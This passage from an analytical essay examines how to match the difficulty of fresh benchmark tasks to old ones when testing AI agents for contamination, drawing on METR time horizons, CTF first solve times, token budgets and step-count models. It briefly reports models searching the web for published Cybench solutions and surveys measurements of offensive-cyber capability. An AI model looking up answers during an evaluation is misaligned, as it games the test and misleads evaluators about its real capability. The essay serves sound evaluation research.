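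### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues suggested an explanation for part of this residual difficulty. In the transcripts they read, agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function with an incentive to probe it as little as possible.

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no factors that they expected to make real work harder than a benchmark task. These include whether the task comes from real life, whether an early mistake could do irreversible damage, whether the environment changes on its own, and whether the agent lacks a ready-made way to check its answer. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on these factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it. The average score was 3.2 out of 16,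 and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than human time alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time did not (R² = 0.25). If the tasks in an old form average three points of messiness and those in its replacement average five, an agent's success rate would be about 16 percentage points lower on the replacement, even if every completion time matched. For an agent working at its horizon, doubling the human time would have about the same effect.

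These figures may exaggerate the effect of messiness. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because they thought current models would struggle with them, and that they meant every factor to make a task harder. They expect a correction based on messiness to work less well for models released long before or long after the study. Messy tasks also tend to be long, and very few short tasks are messy, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate.

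METR's later results may show how quickly such difficulty can change. METR reports that on a public version of one of the function-guessing tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83%. The human completion time had not changed. Because the task was public, exposure to it could in principle have contributed to the improvement, despite Anthropic's assurance to METR.

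Kwa and colleagues also tried making a task messier. The original task asks the agent for a fact from "the AR report", which is stored in a set of nested folders. In the altered version, the folders have random numbers for names, the files have names like "final", and the question no longer mentions the report. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53. At a slope of 0.6, this should have cut o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%, but o1 succeeded 50% of the time. On the original task, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase in the question, it searched more widely.

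There were only about 100 runs. If each version got half of them, the 95% interval for the 16-point rise would extend about 19 points either way, so the messier version may not have been easier for o1. The interval would still exclude the 13-point fall that the success curve predicts. Kwa and colleagues present this as a single example of how hard it is to predict how changing a task will affect agents, and it doesn't establish how often human time and model success move in opposite directions. But a builder might make the same kind of edit to disguise an old task as a new one.

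### Other kinds of task

The evidence so far mostly concerns software and research tasks. In its comparison of domains, METR fitted the same success curve to existing benchmarks, adding an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. It estimated the slope where it had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones, and assumed a slope of 0.6 where it had only an overall score. The strength of the relation between completion time and success varied widely, and METR excluded benchmarks below the 0.25 cutoff mentioned earlier from its main analysis.

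| Benchmark | Substitute for difficulty | Relation to model success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Human time, mostly measured | Average slope about 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes | Much steeper |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Average of two experts' times | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OSWorld (desktop computer use) | Length of human demonstrations | Not measured; slope of 0.6 assumed |
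| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Too weak to use |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Price of the job | No significant correlation for o1 |

By METR's rule of thumb, hard LiveCodeBench problems take people five times as long as easy ones. For the slope to match that of METR's own suite, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long, which METR considers unlikely. The steep slope, about 1.4 by this comparison, suggests that hard programming problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length. They may need a cleverer idea, for example. Human time still separates easy from hard problems on LiveCodeBench because length and difficulty go together there. A builder who wrote long but routine problems could match the times and end up with a much easier version of the test.

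GPQA Diamond is closer to the situation of a builder whose tasks all fall within a narrow band of completion times. It has few questions, they cover a small range of human times, and METR found the relation between time and model success noisy. The relation also weakened as models improved, and the strongest models did little worse on the long questions than on the short ones. METR saw no such weakening on its own suite or on LiveCodeBench. Still, a builder who confirms the relation on older models can't be sure that it holds for the agent under suspicion.

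The weakest results come from proxies for human time, such as video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. To check whether long irrelevant stretches were hiding a relation, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that labels the relevant segments of each video. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant length, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps from the viewer. A person can skip through an hour of footage to answer a short question, so these results are evidence against using video length as a proxy. They don't show whether measured human times would predict success better.

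SWE-Lancer is a harder exception to explain. It consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork with real payouts, and the work resembles HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs, although one would expect them to take more hours. The result surprised METR in 2025, and in January 2026 one of the original study's main authors wrote for METR that he still did not know the reason. Prices may follow hours only loosely, or hours may be a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help show which is true, and until someone does, a builder has no grounds for matching freelance tasks by price.

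Even where human completion time predicts an agent's success within one domain, the same prediction can't be applied to another. METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics contests and science questions in 2025. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs much as a person would. At those ratios, an agent with a 60-minute horizon on software would have a horizon of 36 to 90 seconds on visual computer use. If the slope is 0.6 in both domains, the agent should complete about 90% of five-minute software tasks and 14% to 26% of five-minute computer-use tasks.

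Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found such clicks in more than 75% of them. Clicking takes a person almost no time, so human completion time can't reflect this difficulty. The explanation doesn't obviously apply to WebArena, a set of web tasks on which models also had very short horizons even though they could read the page's underlying structure. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had only an overall score for each agent on OSWorld. But a factor of 40 is far too large for the choice of slope alone to explain, and replacing a few software tasks with browser tasks of equal length would probably make the form much harder.

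### One slope for every model

In March 2026, METR tested whether giving each model its own slope improves the success curve's predictions. It left out one family of tasks for one model, fitted the curve without those results, and predicted the model's success on that family. It repeated this for every model and each of the suite's roughly 80 families. Leaving out whole families matters because a near-copy of a test task in the remaining data would make any method look better than it is.

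METR compared the usual curve with about ten alternatives, including differently shaped curves and methods that assume no particular shape. The usual curve with a single slope for all models predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. Several other methods came next, performing about equally well.

The models' true slopes may still differ. With about 230 tasks, the noise in estimating a slope for each model evidently outweighs the benefit of capturing any real differences. A single slope makes matching easier. If the new tasks take people 1.5 times as long as the old ones, a builder can use that slope to estimate the effect on any agent's success rate, as long as both sets of tasks resemble METR's suite. The comparison of domains gives no reason to expect the same slope on other kinds of tasks.

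Individual slopes are noisy partly because models sometimes fail very short tasks. A steep logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of such failures, so fitting them makes the whole curve shallower. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the record had improved. Imposing the common slope similarly lowers the horizon, to a little over eight hours. A few very short tasks can therefore change the curve's predictions for day-long tasks, where the suite has little data to correct them.

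### A poor proxy and a sturdy trend

In the same analysis, METR calls human completion time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty for models, and names this, together with the choice of tasks, as the biggest source of uncertainty in its results. It still stands by its main finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Both positions are reasonable, because errors too large for a comparison between two forms can have little effect on a trend over many doublings. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon grew from two seconds to 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings. If o3's true horizon were half or double the estimate, the average doubling time over that range would change by less than 10%. On a replacement form, the same factor of two changes the expected score of an agent at its horizon by 15 points.

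METR makes a similar argument about errors in the time labels. Random errors had little effect on the trend in its simulations, and even errors that grow with task length would not change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But most of the longest tasks have no timed baseline, so if the estimates for them are all too high or all too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. METR credits this point to its researcher Tom Cunningham.

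The trend in time horizons is also less sensitive to errors in task difficulty than a comparison between original and replacement tasks, because all the models in METR's study attempted largely the same tasks. If those tasks were harder than expected from their human times, every model's horizon would come out too short, but the growth from one model to the next would look much the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon. In a contamination check, one agent attempts two different sets of tasks, so any difference in residual difficulty between the sets changes the gap between its two scores.

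## First solve times and solve rates from hacking competitions

Timing skilled people is expensive, but hacking competitions provide human solve times for free. Thousands of people regularly compete to solve the same challenges, and the organisers log when each team succeeds. Benchmark builders usually use the fastest team's time, which can be less than a tenth of what a typical expert would need. The gap depends on the number of teams, the rules of the event and, increasingly, the AI agents that competitors use.

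### What a competition records

In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), each challenge contains a secret string, the flag, which a team can reach only by finding and exploiting a deliberate weakness in a program, website or file. The competitions used in agent benchmarks usually offer many independent challenges, which teams attempt in any order over a day or two. These challenges are unusually easy to turn into agentic tasks because a grader only has to compare the submitted string with the flag.

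Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, established the practice of labelling hacking competition tasks with their first solve time, which is the time from a challenge's release to its first solve, known to competitors as "first blood". They consider this measure objective, partly because the first team to solve a challenge often wins extra points or a prize, which gives teams a reason to hurry. Challenges that nobody solves have no first solve time, so the hardest ones are missing from the data.

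The solve rate, or share of teams that solve a challenge, is based on all teams rather than the fastest one, which should make it a better guide to typical competitors than the first solve time. However, its value depends on which teams the organisers count. If 4,500 teams register, 900 try a challenge and 45 solve it, the solve rate is 1% of registered teams or 5% of those that tried. Public scoreboards seldom show which teams tried and failed. Solve rates also depend on interest and stamina. A challenge in an unpopular category can have a low solve rate without being hard. At the Hack The Box event that supplied 17 of Cybench's tasks, only eight of 4,493 teams solved every challenge, and many of the others may have lacked time rather than skill.

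Points are a third possible measure. Some organisers fix them in advance, so the points reflect the organisers' opinion of the difficulty. Two older collections of CTF tasks for agents, InterCode-CTF and the NYU CTF Dataset, have only fixed points. Other organisers use dynamic scoring, in which every challenge starts at the same value and loses value as more teams solve it. The final value adds no information beyond the number of solves and is less convenient to use, because competitions use different formulas and often set a minimum value that all the easy challenges share.

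Competition records also let an evaluator compare a model with the people who took part. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that, on the NYU dataset, Claude 3 beat the median human score for the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training cutoff. This looks like contamination, but checking it would require the median human score for 2023. If the median team also scored close to zero that year, the challenges may simply have been harder.

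### Cybench's 40 tasks

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 tasks from four competitions for professionals so that the first solve times would be spaced roughly evenly on a log scale, from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Sixteen of the tasks are cryptography problems, and the rest come from five other categories. The organisers had kept different records, so Zhang and colleagues derived the first solve times in different ways, although the times look uniform in the published benchmark.

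| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the event |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Organisers' manual announcements, with an assumed release time for one task |

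The Hack The Box times are upper limits on the real first solve times, since one of the other 4,485 teams may have solved a given challenge faster. The eight teams were presumably among the best, so the error may be small, but its size can't be determined from the published figures.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each task, with a limit of 15 actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks, while Llama 3 70B solved 5%. Without hints, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Of the tasks at or below 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for agents.

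They also write that most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded, which doesn't fit their results. The 73% is probably eight of 11 tasks. The eight models' scores add up to 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than half of the 11 tasks.

The break at 11 minutes is sharper than the success curve from the earlier sections would predict. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 11 minutes on this scale and a slope of 0.6, it should have solved about five of the 29 slower tasks, but it solved none. So in 2024, first solve time separated easy from hard tasks better than human completion time usually does. The limit of 15 actions may have sharpened the break by stopping agents before they finished longer tasks they could have solved. Liu and colleagues' later analysis found a much looser relation between first solve time and difficulty for models.

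Those results are out of date. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) ran newer models on Cybench and four other sets. He considers it nearly certain that models have trained on many of the tasks, and several times he caught models searching the web for published solutions. In an update later that year, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench in a single attempt. This isn't directly comparable with the 17.5%, because Anthropic used its own subset and setup, but it shows that Cybench is close to the point where a builder would want fresher and harder tasks.

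Exposure is a problem for public security tasks in general. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that some models could produce a substantial share of the answers to BOTS v1, a public set of security investigations, without tools.

### The effect of field size

Even with perfect records, first solve times from different competitions aren't comparable, because a large field is more likely to include an exceptionally fast team. We can estimate the size of this effect with a simple model in which all teams start at the same time and work independently. Half of them would solve the challenge within four hours, and solving times are log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm, the spread METR estimated for successful baselines.

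The first solve comes after a given time only if every team needs longer than that. With *N* teams, the median first solve time is therefore the time by which each team has a 1 − 0.5^(1/*N*) chance of finishing. For 100 teams, this chance is 0.69%, which corresponds to a point 2.46 standard deviations below the centre of a bell curve, so the median first solve time is 240 × e^(−2.46 × 0.78), or about 35 minutes. For 1,000 teams, the chance is 0.069% and the median first solve time is about 20 minutes.

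The table also shows what happens when solving times are less or more spread out around the same four-hour median.

| Independent teams | Median first solve, spread 0.5 | Spread 0.78 | Spread 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 min | 240 min | 240 min |
| 10 | 113 min | 75 min | 40 min |
| 100 | 70 min | 35 min | 13 min |
| 1,000 | 49 min | 20 min | 5 min |
| 4,493 | 40 min | 14 min | 3 min |

Suppose a builder replaces an old task with a new one, and both had a first solve time of 20 minutes, but 1,000 teams competed on the old task and 100 on the new one. In the middle column's model, a typical team needs four hours for the old task and about two and a quarter hours for the new one. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on 50% of tasks like the old one and 62% of tasks like the new one. That 12-point difference could hide an equally large effect of contamination.

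A builder could correct for this if only field size differed, but the spread of solve times across teams matters just as much, and first solve times don't reveal it. In a field of 1,000 teams, two challenges that both take a typical team four hours could have first solve times of 49 minutes and 5 minutes. The second might depend on one insight that a few people have immediately and most take hours to find. I expect the spread to be wider in a competition than among METR's baseliners, since anyone can enter.

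The entry list also overstates the number of independent teams. Some teams register but never play, and others share tools, training and habits, so their solve times are correlated. The model is therefore better for comparing two fields of competitors than for estimating a typical solve time from the first one.

Chance is less of a problem. With 1,000 teams and a spread of 0.78, 80% of first solves would fall between 13 and 26 minutes, a much narrower range than for a single METR baseline. The first solve time would therefore be a fairly precise measure of how quickly the fastest competitors can work, but a builder whose old labels describe typical experts needs a measure of how quickly typical experts work.

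### Team size, parallel work and release order

METR times one person from the moment they start a task. In a CTF, a first solve at one hour may represent an hour of one person's work or an hour each from five people. A team's time underestimates how long one person would need, and it does so more when the challenge divides easily among team members, for instance when one can read the code while another tests ideas against the server. Extra people help little on challenges that depend on a single chain of reasoning.

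First solve time also includes time when nobody is working on the challenge. Suppose two challenges that each take 30 minutes are released at noon. A person competing alone solves one at 12:30 and the other at 13:00, so the second appears to take twice as long. A team of two would solve both at 12:30. In a real event with dozens of challenges, strong teams often solve the easy ones first, which delays the first solve on the hard ones. The longest first solve time in Cybench, 24 hours and 54 minutes, probably includes sleep and work on other challenges.

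The delay before teams start a challenge lengthens its first solve time, whereas having many teams compete shortens it. The two effects won't cancel, because the delay is short for challenges that teams attempt immediately and may be many hours for those they leave until last.

Organisers often release challenges in waves to keep people playing. Zhang and colleagues could subtract each challenge's release time from its first solve time for SekaiCTF, but not for HKCert. The first solves of MOTP, one of the two HKCert tasks, were announced four hours and 52 minutes into the event. A second wave of challenges had appeared at four hours, and the organisers had rated MOTP as easy, so Zhang and colleagues assumed that it belonged to that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If MOTP was available from the start, the correct time is more than five times as long. GPT-4o solved MOTP when given hints, so the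 longest first solve time among its successes in the main results depends on this assumption.

A builder can avoid some of these problems by comparing challenges only within one competition, where the competitors and rules are the same. This is rarely possible for a replacement form, because the new tasks have to come from a later event. The next best option is to compare successive years of the same event, and the builder should save the logs promptly. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most were missing or inaccessible, and the researchers behind each CTF dataset did not reply when he contacted them.

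### Six minutes or three hours

The choice of human times can make the same generation of models look far weaker or stronger. Peters, a software engineer who calls his study a rough research note, applied METR's time-horizon method to five sets of tasks, ranging from terminal commands that take about a second to Cybench challenges that take hours. The best models he tested, from the first half of 2025, had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks.

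Only the Cybench times came from human records, and nearly all of them were first solve times. Peters estimated the times for the other sets with help from a language model. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the two other CTF collections, so the speed of elite teams also influenced labels for student competitions that had no first solve times. A commenter pointed out that a first solve time is the fastest in a group, not a typical expert's time. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were low. He also suggested that hacking may be harder for models than programming tasks of the same length, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt and the agent gets little feedback.

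Peters and Jack Payne then began extending the study with professional time estimates, which they planned to reconcile with first solve times where these existed. Lyptus Research, a non-profit that grew out of this work, produced the result. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the task times by completing tasks and by giving estimates. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

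The time horizon increased 31-fold, from six minutes to 3.1 hours, but much of that increase probably didn't come from better models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.3 Codex were released about ten months apart. Clark quotes Lyptus's estimate that horizons in this domain have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, ten months of progress would lengthen the horizon by a little over three times, and other differences between the studies would account for the remaining factor of nine or ten. The newest models lie above Lyptus's trend, so progress may account for somewhat more of the increase.

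If we extrapolate back at the same rate, a leading model from April 2025 would have had a horizon of nearly an hour on Lyptus's scale, which would remove most of the tenfold gap between hacking and software that Peters noticed. But the studies differed in more than their time labels. Lyptus added two benchmarks based on real software vulnerabilities and gave agents a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), whereas Peters stopped them after 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF tasks. Both studies included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the cleanest comparison would recompute the horizon of one of these models from the same runs, using each set of human times in turn.

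An unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, puts the Cybench tasks at between 37 minutes and 6.3 hours on the new scale. The old range was two minutes to almost 25 hours. If the summary is right and Lyptus kept the quickest and slowest tasks, the new times are not the old ones multiplied by a constant.

The field-size model fits the bottom of the range well. At a spread of 0.78, a two-minute first solve implies a typical time of 24 minutes in a field of 1,000, or 33 minutes in a field of 4,493. The model fails at the top of the range, where a first solve at almost 25 hours would imply a typical time of 300 hours or more. Time spent waiting or working on other challenges could explain why the hardest tasks had first solve times so far above the professionals' figures. The professionals may also have underestimated how long the hardest tasks take.

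The compression also affects the slope of the success curve. On these figures, the tasks span about nine and a half doublings of first solve time but only a little over three doublings of professional time. The same fall in an agent's success would therefore occur over about a third as many doublings of professional time, making the slope about three times as steep. A builder can't apply a slope from a study that uses professional times to tasks labeled with first solve times.

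Professional times also depend on who does the tasks. *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a call for participants from Lyptus Research, offered people paid work on tasks matched to their skills, and specialists usually finish sooner than generalists. Only ten people covered seven benchmarks, so one person's speed or way of estimating times could also affect many labels of the same type.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also labels its narrow cyber tasks with the time an expert would need. It has timed people on a little over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the rest. AISI describes the resulting time horizons as inexact predictors of what a model can do. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeed on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the upper limits of their horizons are very uncertain. Better human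 times would not resolve this uncertainty, because the suite has too few tasks that these models fail.

### The token budget changes the horizon

An agent's horizon also depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The model and the human times were the same in both cases, but the increase equals about ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

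Part of the increase may come from giving the agent a second chance. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus reran only the attempts that had failed at the lower budget. An agent that fails by bad luck can succeed on a retry without using any extra tokens, but its lucky successes are not retested. If luck alone decided which attempts failed at a given task length, one retry would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. At a slope of 0.6, the retry would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.8, to 8.6 hours. But agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the effect of retrying should be much smaller. Rerunning the failures at two million tokens would measure it.

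More tokens seem to help in their own right. AISI found gains of up to 59% on simulated network attacks when it raised the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens. On its narrow tasks, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. It acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do, but the cap keeps their results comparable.

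Anyone building a new form must use the same token budget as on the old one, and even that may not be enough. A larger budget will make a challenge much easier for an agent if the challenge has a short first solve time but produces long outputs that use up tokens. It may make little difference on a challenge that takes people longer but needs only a few compact commands. Two forms that are equally hard at two million tokens may therefore differ in difficulty at ten million.

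### When competitors use agents

Cybench's first solve times come from competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The best agents available then could solve only the quickest tasks, so it is reasonable to treat those times as human. By late 2025, a model could solve most of a Cybench subset in one attempt, and anyone entering a competition could use a similar model.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that human participants found the harder CTF challenges very difficult when they had eight hours and could consult the leading chatbots of August 2025. These participants were novices and technical users, including some with a background in cybersecurity. By June 2026, RAND reports, users without cyber expertise could solve all of these challenges with agents that run commands themselves. The comparison combines the effects of better models and a better way of using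 them, and it doesn't measure first solve times. But it means that recent competition results may no longer reflect human skill. On AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds 73% of the time.

First solve times are especially easy for AI agents to distort because they depend on a single team. In the earlier example of a four-hour challenge with 1,000 teams and a median first solve of 20 minutes, one team with an agent that finds the flag in five minutes would lower the first solve time to five minutes. The solve rate changes more slowly as teams adopt agents. If 30% of teams would solve the challenge unaided, and a tenth of all teams start using an agent that always solves it, the solve rate rises only to 37%.

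This drift is a particular problem for contamination checks, because the replacement tasks have to be recent. Suppose a builder matches a 2023 challenge with a 2026 challenge that has the same first solve time of two hours. In 2023, that time reflected how long the best people needed. In 2026, it may also mean that none of the competing agents solved the challenge quickly. The builder would then have selected a task on which agents do badly, and an agent that had never seen either task would score lower on the new one.

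Solve rates have the same bias to a lesser degree. If agents let many teams solve the routine challenges, a new challenge with a 5% solve rate will tend to be harder than an old one with the same rate, and harder for agents in particular. Organisers could help by recording which teams used agents and publishing separate results for those that didn't. Banning agents would also work, but only where organisers can enforce the ban, as at a supervised final. Such finals usually have far fewer teams, and the builder would have to allow for that.

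## Step counts and what they assume

A step count doesn't depend on who entered a competition or whether they used AI agents. A builder can often get one by counting the parts of a known solution, without timing anybody. But an agent's success rate can easily differ threefold between two tasks with equal counts, and researchers use the word "step" for several different things.

### Four things called steps

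| What is counted | Known before any agent runs? | What can change the count without changing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a human demonstration, such as clicks or commands | Yes, once somebody has done the task | The demonstrator's habits and how finely the software logs actions |
| Milestones set by the task author | Yes | How finely the author divides the solution |
| Turns an agent takes | No | The model, the scaffold and the token budget |
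| Size of the reference solution | Yes, if a reference exists | The style of whoever wrote it |

Agent turns are the least useful step count for choosing tasks. A builder who has run agents to count their turns also has their success rates, which measure difficulty directly. Turn counts are also ambiguous, because an agent may take 80 turns on a long task that goes well or on a short one where it gets stuck.

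Milestones are available in advance, but their number depends on how the author divides the task. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. A builder who replaced it with a task of nine small steps would match the milestone count but probably produce a much easier task.

Some benchmarks grade agents by the milestones they reach. ExploitBench does this for 41 real flaws in a browser component, using the same sequence of milestones for each. In the joint British-American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, so a pass-or-fail grade would have given it zero. The leading American models reached it on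 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Since every flaw has the same milestones, their number can't explain why those models reached the final one on about half of the flaws and not on the rest.

### Patch size in OmniCode

For coding tasks, the reference patch (the set of edits that fixes the problem) offers a count that needs no judgement about where one step ends. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, a benchmark of software tasks in Python, Java and C++, define a patch's complexity as:

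complexity = files changed + hunks + lines changed / 10

A hunk is a continuous block of edits. A fix that changes 20 lines in two places in one file scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. All five models tested with the main scaffold did best at bug fixing in Python, where reference patches are simplest, and worst in C++, where they are most complex. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also show a difference within each language.

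| Language | Bugs fixed | Average complexity, all bugs | Bugs it fixed | Bugs it did not fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 68.9% | 7.1 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| Java | 15.6% | 19.2 | 5.9 | 21.7 |
| C++ | 8.0% | 47.6 | 11.6 | 50.7 |

Comparing bugs within a language is more useful for a builder because it doesn't mix patch size with the other differences between Python and C++. But averages can exaggerate the gap in patch size between fixed and unfixed bugs, since a few enormous patches among the unfixed ones would raise their average a lot.

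Sonwane and colleagues also capped spending at $2 per task and counted any run that exceeded the cap as a failure. Claude often exceeded the cap on the Java and C++ tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 fixed fewer Python bugs than Claude but about twice as many in Java and more than twice as many in C++. When the researchers discarded the runs that went over budget, Claude led across the tasks. So patch size partly predicts the cost of a fix, and a higher cap might weaken the relation between patch size and success.

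The relation between patch size and difficulty also depends on the kind of work. OmniCode asks agents to write tests as well as fixes. Its reference tests in C++ are about three times as complex as those in Java (38.0 against 11.9), but all five models did better at writing C++ tests. The two languages differ in other ways, including the incorrect fixes that the agents' tests had to reject, so size may still matter in test writing. But a builder can't use patch size to compare a bug fix with a test-writing task. Partly for this reason, researchers have tried many other predictors drawn from code and task text.

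### The argument for counting steps

If an agent has a probability *r* of completing each step, and a task has *n* steps, its chance of completing the whole task is:

p = r^n

At 98% per step, an agent completes 72% of 16-step tasks and 52% of 32-step tasks. The formula rests on four premises:

- Every step can fail, and the agent needs all of them.
- Every step has the same chance of success.
- Failures are independent, so trouble on one step says nothing about the next.
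- The agent can't repair a failure.

Real tasks violate all four assumptions. The table starts from a task with 32 steps and a 98% chance of success on each, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Half of the steps never fail | 72% |
| One step has a 30% chance of success | 16% |
| On half of the attempts every step is certain, and on the other half each has a 96% chance | 64% |
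| The agent notices and repairs half of its failures | 72% |

If one step in a 32-step task has a 30% chance of success instead of 98%, the success rate for the whole task falls to less than a third of what it was, although the average chance per step only drops from 98% to just under 96%. A builder who wants to match two tasks therefore needs to know the difficulty of the hardest step more than the number of steps. Difficulty also depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. A 32-step task in an environment where it can detect and undo them can be as easy as a 16-step task in an environment where it can do neither.

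The formula also doesn't specify how large a step should be. A 52% chance of completing the whole task is 98% per step over 32 steps, or 93% per milestone over nine. Either description works for that one task, but *r* carries over to a new task only if the new task's author divides the solution into steps as difficult as those in the original. To do that, the author must already be able to judge difficulty, which the step count was supposed to measure.

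### A half-life measured in human time

Human completion time offers a way around the choice of step size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t / T)

Here *t* is the task's human time and *T* is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. An hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks that the agent must complete in a row, so there is no need to decide how many steps it contains. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do two.

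Ord fitted this curve to Kwa and colleagues' data and judged that it fit about as well as their logistic curve, despite having one parameter per agent instead of two. The curve puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents recover badly from mistakes. He said the claim still needed a formal statistical test.

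The curve fit people less well. Given the human baseliners' horizon of an hour and a half, a constant failure rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. One explanation is that people catch and correct their errors. Another is that the baseliners differed in skill. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, those who had not yet failed late in a long task would mostly be the skilled ones.

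### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal test on METR's data, using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the half-life model:

p = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

This is Ord's curve when *k* = 1, and when *k* is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result and dropped a constant failure rate as his default. Agents succeed more often than under his original model on tasks longer than their horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

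The differences matter to anyone who uses a curve to judge whether a replacement form is harder. The table gives success rates for an agent with a 60-minute horizon, except in the last column, which gives them for a person with the same horizon.

| Human time | Half-life | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 74% | 66% |
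| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 9% | 22% |

If fresh tasks take people two hours instead of one, the half-life model predicts a 25-point drop from the extra length, while METR's curve predicts a 15-point drop. An evaluator using the half-life model could therefore mistake ten points of inflation from contamination for a difference in difficulty.

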